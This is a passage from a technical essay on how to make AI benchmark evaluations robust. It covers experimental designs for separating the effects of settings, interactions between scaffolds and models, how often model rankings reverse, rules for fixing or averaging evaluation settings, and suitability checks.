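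In a second HEPTABench experiment, the physics tools helped every model. Four leading systems calculated how many particles of a hypothetical kind a detector would find. Without the tools, 3 of 20 attempts scored at least 0.9, compared with all 20 when the tools were supplied. In early trials, the GPT models did not use the tools until the system prompt described them as available and preferable. The Claude models used them without that description. The effect of supplying tools to the GPT models therefore depended on the wording of the prompt.

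Measuring success as a percentage unavoidably creates part of the difference between Haiku and GPT-5.5. Suppose a setting doubles the odds of solving any task. A model that solves 50% of tasks would rise to 67%, but one that solves 90% would rise only to 95%. The setting interacts with the model on the percentage scale, even though it changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success) by the same amount for both models. Comparing effects in log-odds can help when one model scores near 100%, although no scale can recover an effect from a score of exactly 100%.

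Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used log-odds to analyse 143 public runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, splitting each agent's ability into parts for the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. The model accounts for 88% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%. In a group of 35 SWE-bench Verified runs where models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate their effects, the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%. The pairing effect is statistically significant on both benchmarks, but Bulut considers it small enough for an additive model to be a good approximation.

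That is true for predicting an agent's score, which depends mostly on the model. But a ruggedness test measures the effect of the scaffold, and the pair part is large compared with the scaffold part. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation in log-odds is 0.47 for the scaffold part and 0.31 for the pair part. A scaffold's effect on one model therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another. Some of the pair part comes from noise and from unrecorded differences between versions, so the true interaction is smaller than 0.31.

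*Beyond the Model* found that the direction of the interaction between scaffold and model can depend on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.0 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.7 for the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently scored higher in OpenCode. An evaluator who tested the scaffold on only one of these benchmarks could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

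### Adding runs to separate the effects

For seven settings with two levels each, the usual plans are:

| Plan | Runs | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-run design | 8 | single effects from each other |
| Twelve-run design | 12 | single effects from each other, with interactions spread thinly across columns |
| Eight runs plus their mirror image | 16 | single effects from pairs |
| Standard resolution V design | 64 | single effects and pairs, all from each other |
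| Every combination | 128 | all effects |

Bulut notes that one run of SWE-bench Verified can cost hundreds of dollars. At $300 a run, the eight-run design would cost $2,400, the design with mirror-image runs $4,800, and the 64-run design $19,200. Repeating each run once to estimate the noise would double these amounts.

The mirror-image runs are usually the best use of extra runs. The tester can do the first eight, look at the results, and add the other eight only if the results seem ambiguous. Vander Heyden and colleagues describe expanding small designs this way after a first look at the effects. The delay does little harm even if the provider changes the model between batches. Each setting is at + in half of the runs in each batch, so a change that shifts all scores equally cancels out.

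Interactions between pairs of settings are still mixed with each other after this expansion. If the token limit interacts with the extractor, the 16 runs can show that an interaction exists, but not which of three possible pairs is responsible. If the token limit and the extractor have large single effects and the other settings have none, their interaction is the most plausible explanation, and a few more runs can check it. The expansion also leaves single effects mixed with some three-setting interactions, the kind that could explain the gap in Liu's data.

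With only five settings, 16 runs are enough to estimate every pair's interaction separately. The tester lists all 16 combinations of the first four settings, then gives the fifth a + if the product of the other four signs is + and a − otherwise. This resolution V design estimates an average, five single effects and ten pair interactions, which uses all 16 scores and leaves none to estimate the noise. Each pair's interaction is also still mixed with the interaction among the other three settings.

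In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used this design to test five changes to how small language models are built and trained, and ran each of the 16 combinations with two seeds. The large gains mostly added up, but several small interactions appeared with both seeds. For example, one change to the attention mechanism (the part that lets a model relate one word to others) reduced the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.019 when made alone, but increased it by 0.002 when averaged over the 16 combinations.

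Repeating the runs mattered as much as the choice of design. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, much as Dong's method does, and the estimate was almost six times too high. The repeated runs revealed effects that this estimate had hidden. But they could not separate interactions between two changes from interactions among three, because every repeat used the same 16 combinations.

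Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, plan to use the same design on AI agents. They will add five features, including subagents, a to-do list and a planning mode, to a coding scaffold called pi, and run 16 of the 32 combinations with two models and repeated attempts at each task. They assume that interactions among three or more features are negligible, and cite a study of configurable software in which interactions between pairs were the most common.

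Liu's data show how well such a plan works without repeats. The 16 combinations with an odd number of components form a resolution V design, as do the 16 with an even number. The estimated effect of tools is +0.158 in the odd half and +0.165 in the even half, so either half would have given a good estimate. The estimates for planning agree less closely, at −0.051 in the odd half and −0.016 in the even half. An evaluator who needed to know the effect of planning would have learned more by repeating the runs than by choosing a more elaborate design.

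### Testing several models

The simplest way to find interactions between settings and models is to run the same design on each model and compare the settings' effects. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes how to calculate interactions in a table of models and scaffolds. For each pair, the tester averages the repeated runs and subtracts the sum of the overall average, the model effect and the scaffold effect. The remainder is the interaction, and the spread of the repeated runs measures the noise.

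Liu's results provide an example, because the study also included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Components | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.369 | 0.3265 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.3265 |

Reflection lowered the smaller model's score by 0.072 and raised the larger model's by the same amount, so the average across the two models is the same with and without it. Runs with ten seeds confirmed a drop of 0.040 for the smaller model (p = 0.008), but the gain for the larger model comes from a single run. If both effects are real, an evaluator who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that reflection doesn't affect scores.

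A comparison in one context can also exaggerate the difference between models. Averaged over all 16 combinations with tools, reflection raises the smaller model's score by 0.008 and the larger model's by 0.023. Planning and memory lower both scores, and structured reasoning raises both. Most of these effects are too small to distinguish from noise, but the agreement suggests that averages over many combinations may carry over between models better than individual comparisons do.

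Testing three models takes three times as many runs as testing one. The extra runs are worthwhile when the purpose is to compare models, because only a setting that changes their scores by different amounts affects the comparison. Someone tracking one model over time needs to test only that model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds when the aim is to evaluate the models. It notes that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing the overall score.

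Baltes and Treude examined 226 experiments that compared scaffolds or their configurations, and found that 35 never changed the scaffold alone. In 115, at least one comparison changed the model and the scaffold together. No analysis can show which of the two caused the difference in such a comparison, and the same problem arises in an eight-run design when two settings share a column.

### Screening first

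An evaluator with many settings and a limited budget can start with a small design and then study only the settings with large effects. For example, a twelve-run design might show that three of ten settings matter. The evaluator would then run all eight combinations of those three, twice each, with the other settings at their nominal levels. This takes 28 runs in total, compared with 1,024 for every combination of ten settings. The second stage separates all the interactions among the three settings, and the evaluator can estimate the noise from the repeats.

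The first stage can discard a setting whose effects cancel out. In the table above, reflection had no average effect, although it may have mattered to both models. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can keep a setting for the second stage if there is good reason to expect an interaction, even if its average effect is small. For example, the extraction pattern belongs in the second stage whenever the token limit does.

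Running the first stage on fewer tasks saves money but makes small effects harder to detect. Bulut shows that 25 well-chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks can predict an agent's score on all 500 with an average error of 3.2 points. That may be accurate enough to find a 15-point effect, but not to show that a setting changes the score by no more than 2 points. The second stage should therefore use the full benchmark.

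## Can a change of settings reverse the ranking of models?

A setting that moves every model's score by the same amount leaves their ranking intact, but a setting that favours one model can reverse it. Suppose model A leads model B by g points, and a change of settings moves A's score by a points and B's by b points. A's lead becomes

g + a − b,

so B overtakes A if b − a is greater than g. A setting that costs both models 30 points therefore reverses nothing, while one that costs A 2 points and leaves B alone is enough to reverse a 1-point lead.

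### Same ranking, incomparable scores

Even a setting that shifts all models' scores by the same amount can distort comparisons between reports. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a programming scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Claude led by 22 points in both, but a reader who found Claude's 34% in one report and GPT-5's 46% in another would think that GPT-5 was 12 points better.

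Using different software packages can cause the same problem. In their SafetyRepro study, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA through three popular packages with nominally the same settings. It scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, a test of social bias that only two of the packages include, it scored 91.0% and 68.3%. The packages score different forms of the answers, and each drew its own 300 questions, so it's unclear which difference caused the gaps. The experiment also covered only one model, so it can't show whether a ranking would change.

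### A reversal between two leading models

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 31 | 36 | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 33 | 22 | 27 | 11 | 6 |
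| PI | 38 | 19 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| openJiuwen | 34 | 26 | 26 | 18 | 5 |

Claude leads GPT by 5 tasks in OpenHands but trails it by 19 in PI. Switching from OpenHands to PI lowers Claude's score by 17 tasks and raises GPT's by 7, so b − a is 24 tasks, far more than Claude's lead in OpenHands.

Each count comes from one scored run per task, so chance could explain the smaller lead. Liu and Han found that a median of 13% of results on hard programming tasks changed on a rerun. At that rate, about 8 of these 63 results would change. By the formula given earlier, the standard deviation would be √(8/2) = 2 tasks for one count and 2.8 tasks for the gap between two models. Claude's 5-task lead is less than two standard deviations, while GPT's 19-task lead is almost seven. The evidence is therefore strong that PI suits GPT much better than Claude, but weaker that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

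One known difference is that PI sets no default time limit on commands. GPT usually sets its own limits, but in 34 PI runs on two benchmarks, the final command never finished. Those runs are spread over five models, so they can explain only part of Claude's loss.

GPT solves more tasks than Claude in three of the four scaffolds. It also leads by 35 to 31 when each model uses its developer's own product, and by 38 to 36 when each uses its best scaffold. Claude leads in OpenHands, so an evaluator who used only that scaffold would rank Claude above GPT.

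### Counting reversals on question benchmarks

SafetyRepro (May 2026) measured how often such reversals happen when evaluators stay within documented practice. Li and colleagues tested three open models: Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, and Yi-1.5, with 9 billion. Besides TruthfulQA and BBQ, they used CrowS-Pairs, which also tests for social bias; ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises implicit hate speech; and XSTest, which tests whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

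The experiment combined four prompt templates, three sampling settings, three numbers of worked examples and two scoring methods. Scoring written answers allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Sampling settings don't affect likelihood scoring, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs works only with likelihood scoring, so it has 12. With three models and four other benchmarks, the experiment produces 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 scores.

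For each pair of models, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which the first model scores higher, N₋ the number in which the second does, and |C| the number of all configurations, including ties. Then

reversal rate = min(N₊, N₋) ÷ |C|.

A rate of 0 means that no two configurations disagree about which model is better. The maximum is 0.5, when the configurations split evenly.

For the least stable pair of models on TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations (0.479) gave the opposite ranking from the majority. If two evaluators each picked a configuration at random, they would disagree about half the time over which model was more truthful.

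The table gives the reversal rate of the least stable pair on each benchmark, first with all configurations and then with three restrictions that Li and colleagues used as checks.

| Benchmark | All | Written answers only | Likelihoods only | Milder settings only | Well-parsed answers only | Orderings found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 0.407 | 0.479 | 5 |
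| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.407 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 0.444 | 0.361 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.282 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 3 |

The first is the measurand check described earlier, which examines each scoring method separately. On TruthfulQA, Mistral ranked first, Qwen second and Yi last in all 12 likelihood configurations. With written answers and the simplest template, Yi came first. Mixing the two measurands therefore accounts for part of the 0.479 rate, but the rate is still 0.361 for written answers alone.

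The second check kept only the core tier, which excludes the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7. Reversals disappeared on CrowS-Pairs but remained common on the other four benchmarks. The third check kept only configurations in which the harness could read at least 95% of every model's answers. The reversal rates hardly changed, so unreadable answers are not the main cause of the reversals.

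On XSTest, all six possible orderings of the three models occurred, so an evaluator could have presented any model as the best or the worst at avoiding needless refusals. One ordering appeared only at a temperature of 0.7, and the milder settings produced the other five.

Interactions account for 41% to 54% of the variance in the written-answer scores, depending on the benchmark, while average differences between the models account for 2% to 25%. Only interactions that involve the models can change a ranking, but the published interaction shares also include interactions between settings alone.

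### How far the result reaches

All three models are small, and Li and colleagues compressed them to fit on a consumer graphics card. They also used only one sample of about 295 questions per benchmark. Their follow-up tests suggest that neither the compression nor the sample explains the reversals. Without compression, the models ranked in the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons. On three smaller samples of the TruthfulQA questions, the order also stayed the same, apart from one tie.

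Model size may matter more. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the range of XSTest scores across four configurations fell from 34.6 points to 6.8, while the range on TruthfulQA rose from 49.4 to 63.1. A larger version of Yi showed the same pattern. The XSTest result may therefore not carry over to larger models, although rankings could still reverse within a smaller range if the models' scores are also closer together.

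A more basic problem is that the reversal rate doesn't account for the size of the gap, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty. If two models were equally good, each would lead in about half the configurations by chance, giving a rate near 0.5. On BBQ, the three models' average scores are within 3.3 points of each other, so many of the reversals there could be near-ties.

Some reversals are clearly larger than that. With written answers, no worked examples and a temperature of 0, Mistral led Qwen on TruthfulQA by at least 15 points under the simplest template. Qwen led under a more detailed template that presents each item as a multiple-choice question.

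A better measure would count only reversals larger than noise. The evaluator chooses a margin m, such as twice the standard error of the gap between the two models, and counts a configuration for a model only if that model leads by more than m:

reversal rate beyond noise = min(N₊(m), N₋(m)) ÷ |C|.

Suppose A's lead over B in eight configurations is +6, +4, +1, +0.5, −0.5, −1, −1 and −5 points. B leads in four of them, so the ordinary rate is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. With a margin of 3 points, A leads in two configurations and B in one, so the rate is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125.

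A few false reversals would remain. If two models are equally good, each will lead by more than two standard errors by chance about 2.5% of the time, or in roughly one configuration out of 48. A single contrary result in a large experiment is therefore weak evidence of a reversal, and the evaluator should rerun that configuration before reporting one.

### Near-ties in a study of diffusion models

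A recent result on diffusion language models depends heavily on the margin. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. A decoding method determines which blanks to fill at each step. *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared seven decoding methods using prompt templates common in earlier research. It ranked ways of running one model rather than different models, but a template can reverse either kind of ranking.

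Kendall's tau measures agreement between templates as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On GSM8K, tau averaged 0.539 for the model LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 0.477 for its successor, LLaDA-1.5, so about one pair in four changed order between two typical templates.

In the published scores for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, 11 of the 21 pairs of methods changed order across the six GSM8K templates, but most of these changes were tiny. Moving an unchanged set-up to a different graphics card changed its accuracy by up to 1.1 points. If a reversal counts only when each method leads the other by more than 1.1 points with at least one template, just one of the 11 remains. In that pair, AdaBlock-dLLM led Elastic-Cache by 1.2 points with one template and trailed it by 2.1 with another. The weakest method, dKV-Cache-Decode, came last with all six templates.

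Zhang, Ren and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is real because the 95% interval for tau, calculated by resampling the questions, is only 0.22 to 0.62. But resampling adds noise, which reorders methods with similar scores and lowers tau, so the interval would look much the same if most of the reversals were between nearly tied methods.

They also report that averaging over templates makes the ranking much more stable, with a tau of 0.94. That tau is between the ranking averaged over all eight templates (two were for another benchmark) and the ranking averaged over seven of the same eight, so the two were bound to be similar. Comparing the average over the first three GSM8K templates with the average over the other three gives a tau of 0.62, only slightly better than for single templates. Averaging can't reliably rank methods that are almost equally good.

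### When rankings hold

There is also good evidence that rankings can survive large changes in scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main thing researchers learn from benchmarks, because rankings carry over between datasets much better than accuracy does. Its main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When researchers trained the leading image models from scratch on a deliberately different dataset of the same size, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

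The Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit, in which Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, found similar stability for AI agents. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed, so a valid solution could fail. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight had the environment faults described earlier, and some tasks had more than one kind of problem. Repairs to the tests raised success rates the most. On one task that required a program valid in both C and Python, the rate rose from 5% to 80%.

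The repairs changed the scores of individual agents by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely moved. Its Spearman correlation was 0.958, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places an agent moved and n is the number of agents. For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved between one and two places. None moved more than three.

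This is a milder test than a change of scaffold. The two versions share 61 unchanged tasks, which guarantees some agreement between the rankings. The repairs also mostly helped agents that were already strong, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. Widening the gap between strong and weak agents doesn't change their order, but agents with similar scores can still change places.

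The size of the gaps between models' scores also explains much of the pattern in the scaffold experiment by Li, Zhou and colleagues. On Terminal-Bench 4, the best and worst models were 43 to 54 points apart, depending on the scaffold, and eight of the ten pairs of models kept the same order in all four scaffolds. On TUA-Bench, which tests general computer work through the command line, the best and worst were only 4 to 15 points apart, and four of the ten pairs kept their order.

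*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows the same contrast within a single ranking. Changing the prompt moved some of its 15 models by up to ten places on one measure. But scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale could move a model several places. The best and worst groups stayed apart with all three prompts.

Stability also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, and the intervals don't overlap. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instructions to a model that marks other models' answers never changed the ranking on MT-Bench, a conversation test. But on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test with factual answers, tau between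 rewordings was only 0.18. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that an objective benchmark has a stable ranking.

If the effects of models and scaffolds simply added up, the models would rank in the same order on every scaffold. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an additive formula explains 98.9% of the variance in a set of SWE-bench leaderboard scores, but this is only weak evidence that rankings carry over between scaffolds. The formula estimates 16 quantities from 20 scores, so it would explain about 79% of the variance even in random numbers.

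A ranking is most likely to hold when the models are far apart, the scoring method stays the same, and few answers fail because of time limits, token limits or unreadable formatting. Differences in training can also make a setting favour one model. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that rankings on different benchmarks agree more after every model receives the same training for each test. This suggests that part of the usual disagreement comes from how much each model had already been trained on that kind of task.

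An evaluator can check a particular ranking with the small designs described earlier by running both models under every configuration and using A's lead as the response. Each setting then has an effect on the lead. If interactions between settings are small, the smallest lead that any combination of the tested levels would produce is

average lead − ½ × (sum of the sizes of all the effects on the lead).

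For example, if model A leads by 6 points on average and three settings change the lead by 5, 3 and 1 points, its smallest lead is 6 − (5 + 3 + 1)/2 = 1.5 points. A stays ahead under all eight combinations of settings, but a 1.5-point lead is smaller than the noise in many benchmarks. The estimate of the smallest lead is somewhat pessimistic, because noise makes even settings that have no effect appear to have a small one.

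## Which settings should be fixed, limited, averaged over or only reported?

A ruggedness test estimates how much each setting changes the score, and the written protocol then needs a rule for each one. The right rule depends on more than the size of the effect. For example, a token limit and a prompt template might each change the score by 5 points, but the evaluator can remove the token limit's effect by setting the limit high enough, whereas any template they choose will still affect the score.

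### A rule for each kind of setting

Some settings define the measurand, so the evaluator should fix them before the test and name them wherever the score appears, not only in an appendix. For example, "60% of tasks solved" and "60% of tasks solved with internet access" are results of different measurements.

The evaluator should fix any incidental setting that is influential and controllable, at the best value if there is one. For example, an answer extractor has to find the answer the model gave, so the evaluator can compare several extractors with human markers on a sample of responses, keep the most accurate one and state its version.

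Time, memory and token limits no longer affect the score once they are high enough, so the evaluator raises each one until the score stops changing, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers did for version 4.0. Other evaluators then don't have to copy the limits exactly, since any higher value should give the same score.

Other influential settings have no correct value. An instruction might have four clear wordings, for example, and any one of them may happen to suit one model. The evaluator should average the score over several values of such a setting and report the spread.

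If the whole 90% interval for a setting's effect lies within the tolerance, the evaluator only has to record the value used. If the effect is not statistically significant but the interval extends beyond the tolerance, the setting should stay fixed until more runs show whether the effect is within the tolerance.

Finally, evaluators cannot control some influences, such as how busy a provider's servers are. They can watch for these with a system suitability check, a quick test that the procedure still works as it did when they validated it.

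The table applies these rules to an invented benchmark of coding tasks, with a tolerance of 2 points.

| Setting | Test result | Rule in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | changes the measurand | no access, and "offline" in the name of the score |
| Attempts per task | changes the measurand | average of five separate attempts |
| Scaffold | +9 points (90% interval +7 to +11) | one named scaffold and version |
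| Time limit per task | score levels off after 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Output token limit | 3% of responses cut off at 32,000 tokens, 0.1% at 128,000 | 128,000 tokens |
| Wording of instructions | 5 points between best and worst of four; the best differs by model | average of all four, with their standard deviation |
| Temperature | +0.4 points (−0.6 to +1.4) | 0.6 or 1.0, recorded with the score |
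| System message | +1.5 points (−0.2 to +3.2) | fixed until more runs settle it |
| Load on the provider's servers | not controllable | check failed requests and timeouts in every run |

The temperature rule covers only the two temperatures tested, so an evaluator who wanted to use a temperature of 0 would have to test it first. The time limit is twice the time at which the score levelled off, which leaves some room for a slower model.

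### How far can a setting drift before it matters?

Fixing a numerical setting exactly may be stricter than necessary. Vander Heyden and colleagues calculate an interval within which an influential factor stops having a significant effect:

nominal level ± (high level − low level) × critical effect ÷ (2 × size of the effect).

Their example comes from the tablet assay described earlier. The nominal pH was 6.8, and the test compared 6.5 with 7.1. The higher pH increased the resolution, a measure of how well the method separates two substances, by 0.427, which is more than the critical effect of 0.370. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.370 ÷ (2 × 0.427) = 0.26, so the interval runs from 6.54 to 7.06. Vander Heyden and colleagues conclude that a laboratory keeping the pH between 6.6 and 7.0 will no longer see a significant effect.

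The formula assumes that resolution rises linearly with pH, so a rise of 0.427 over 0.6 pH units means a rise of 0.370 over the interval's width of 0.52 units. The factor must also have a numerical scale, and the two test levels must be equally far from the nominal one.

For AI evaluations, the critical effect is a poor basis for the interval because it depends on the noise in the experiment. A noisier test has a larger critical effect and gives a wider interval, so a careless tester would let users vary the setting more than a careful one would. The critical effect also depends on the significance level. It is 0.370 at the 10% level and 0.500 at the 5% level, where the effect of pH is no longer significant.

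Replacing the critical effect with the tolerance avoids both problems. Suppose a test compares temperatures of 0.4 and 1.0 around a nominal 0.7 and finds a 3-point effect, and the tolerance is 1 point. The interval is then 0.7 ± 0.6 × 1 ÷ (2 × 3), or 0.6 to 0.8. If the effect could plausibly be as large as 5 points, using 5 in the formula is the cautious choice and narrows the interval to 0.64 to 0.76.

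The straight-line assumption fails badly for limits. In the invented time-limit example above, the agent solved 40 tasks in 15 minutes, 60 in an hour and 70 in eight hours. A straight line from the first score to the last predicts that raising the limit from 15 minutes to one hour would add about 3 tasks, but it actually added 20.

### Suitability limits from the worst case

Once a method is in use, chemists also need to know that the equipment is working properly on a given day. Vander Heyden and colleagues quote an older ICH guideline under which a robustness evaluation should lead to a set of system suitability parameters. They propose basing the limits for these parameters on the worst conditions the robustness test covered.

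The calculation starts from the average result and subtracts half of each important effect. In the tablet assay, the average resolution was 5.807, and five factors had effects of 0.427, 1.011, 0.408, 0.584 and 0.380. The worst predicted resolution is therefore

5.807 − (0.427 + 1.011 + 0.408 + 0.584 + 0.380) ÷ 2 = 4.40.

The chemists then ran the assay three times under that worst combination. The resolution averaged 4.80, and the lower end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval was 4.65. A laboratory could use the prediction, the average or the lower end of the interval as its limit. The prediction is the least strict and needs no extra runs.

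Vander Heyden and colleagues give two practical reasons for this approach. Limits that analysts choose from experience in the original laboratory are often too strict, and other laboratories keep violating them. But accepting any resolution at which the assay still works would be too lenient. If a method normally gives a resolution of about 6 and now gives 2, something has changed, even if the analyst can still measure the substance.

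In AI evaluations, the equivalent of resolution is a measure of whether the harness is working, such as the share of answers it can read. Suppose a twelve-run test of GPQA-Diamond finds that the harness reads 99.2% of answers on average, and that three settings change this share by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points. The lowest predicted share is 99.2 − (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 98.6%. With that as the limit, a run with eight repeats of the 198 questions would fail if more than 22 of its 1,584 responses were unreadable.

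The limit also has to keep the possible drop in score within the tolerance. Unreadable answers can lower the score by at most their own share, so 1.4% of them can lower it by at most 1.4 points. If the worst predicted share of readable answers had been 96%, the possible drop of 4 points would exceed a tolerance of 2, and the evaluator should repair the extractor before setting any limit. The chemists' guidance similarly recommends suitability limits only for methods whose main result is already robust.

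Evaluators can calculate limits for other checks in the same way.

| Check in every run | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of answers the harness could read | a template or extractor that doesn't suit the model |
| Share of responses cut off | a provider's undisclosed token limit; a model stuck in repetition |
| Share of tasks that timed out | slow servers; a scaffold that wastes time |
| Share of requests that failed | rate limits; outages |
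| Score of a reference model | changes in the harness, the provider or the task environment |

These checks should cover each run separately, because averages can hide a failure. In SafetyRepro, the harness could read 88% of the ToxiGen answers on average with the step-by-step template, but only 48% in the worst configuration. Requiring at least 95% of answers to be readable for every score would have rejected 33 of the study's 612 scores.

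The last check in the table is common when several companies offer a model. According to Epoch AI, evaluators try to replicate known scores through a third-party provider before they trust it. The developer's own service could provide the reference score, but it often has weaker data security, so evaluators may not want to send it a private benchmark. They could use a public one instead. However, comparing scores can miss smaller problems. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.3, and only a drop of about 4.5 points or more would stand out. Counts of failed or cut-off responses can reveal a problem much sooner.

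### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each?

The sample protocol fixes one scaffold for every model, so a difference in scores can't come from different tools, prompts or stopping rules. Other evaluators can also repeat the test easily, especially if the scaffold is small and open, like mini-SWE-agent, and they can compare next year's models with this year's.

But the same scaffold can suit one model much better than another, as the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and PI showed above. Testing both models in the same scaffold, whichever it is, therefore still favours one of them. Using two or three standard scaffolds and publishing the score for each would show readers whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

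The alternative is to test each model in the scaffold that suits it best. This is closer to what customers buy, and it better shows what a model can do, since a poor scaffold can hide an ability. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaderboard mostly works this way. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%, on 74 tasks. Each score measures a model and a product together, and the 0.6-point gap is less than half a task.

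This approach is hard to apply evenly. The same leaderboard lists GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, in Anthropic's Claude Code at 5.1%, so not every model was tested in a product designed around it. Epoch AI's warning about optimising for the test also applies.

Choosing the best result also inflates the score. If a model is equally good in four scaffolds and each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. The score of a model tested in only one scaffold isn't inflated this way. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and calculating the score on another, and by trying the same number of scaffolds for every model.

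The choice may also be unstable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, particularly when the budget is small. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the average score minus an allowance for uncertainty. A prompt that averaged 78% over ten runs would then rank above one that scored 80% in a single lucky run. The same rule would work for scaffolds.

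### Averaging over prompts

Averaging scores over many prompt wordings means evaluators don't have to defend one arbitrary choice. Mizrahi and colleagues argued for this in *State of What Art* (2024), which tested models on thousands of paraphrased instructions. The main objection has been that 100 templates would normally take 100 times as many answers as one.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, largely remove that objection with a method called PromptEval. It works in three steps:

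1. Give each template a small share of the questions, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts whether an answer will be correct. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer are a number for the template minus a number for the difficulty of the question.
3. Use the fitted model to fill in the missing answers, then calculate a score for each template.

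With 100 templates and 1,000 questions, 2,000 answers are enough to test each template on 20 questions and each question with two templates. The other 98,000 results are predicted. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates of the distribution of scores over 100 templates with a budget of two ordinary evaluations.

The evaluator can then choose which part of the distribution to report. The median describes the score from a typical prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert in writing prompts could achieve. The 5% quantile suggests what someone with no experience writing prompts might get. These interpretations depend on the templates, which may not resemble what experts or beginners write.

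In its simplest form, the model behind these predictions also assumes that a good template improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Without additional information about the templates and questions, it can't represent a template that helps with algebra and hurts with geometry.

Automatically generated templates can be wrong. For *State of What Art*, a language model wrote 5,044 paraphrases for two benchmarks, and human checkers rejected about one in eight. Averaging can also hide faults in the harness. If the harness can't read the answers to 10 of 100 templates, those templates score near zero and lower the average by almost a tenth of its value. The evaluator should repair or exclude such templates before averaging, since their scores reflect the harness more than the model.

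### Randomising the settings for each question

When scores are averaged over complete runs, all questions within a run still share the same settings. If a model does unusually badly with that run's template, its score for the whole run will be too low. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead randomly chooses the worked examples, task description, prompt format and answer-option labels separately for each question.

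Choosing a random template for each question reduces the error that templates add to the score. Suppose each template raises or lowers a model's chance of a correct answer by 4 points. With one template for the whole run, the score is 4 points off. With a random template for each of 100 questions, the errors mostly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of 4 ÷ √100 = 0.4 points. Ordinary sampling noise remains in both cases.

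When questions in a run share settings, their marks rise and fall together, which increases the variance of the total. Randomisation reduces this correlation. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the average correlation between questions fell from 0.46 to 0.12. On Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, it fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

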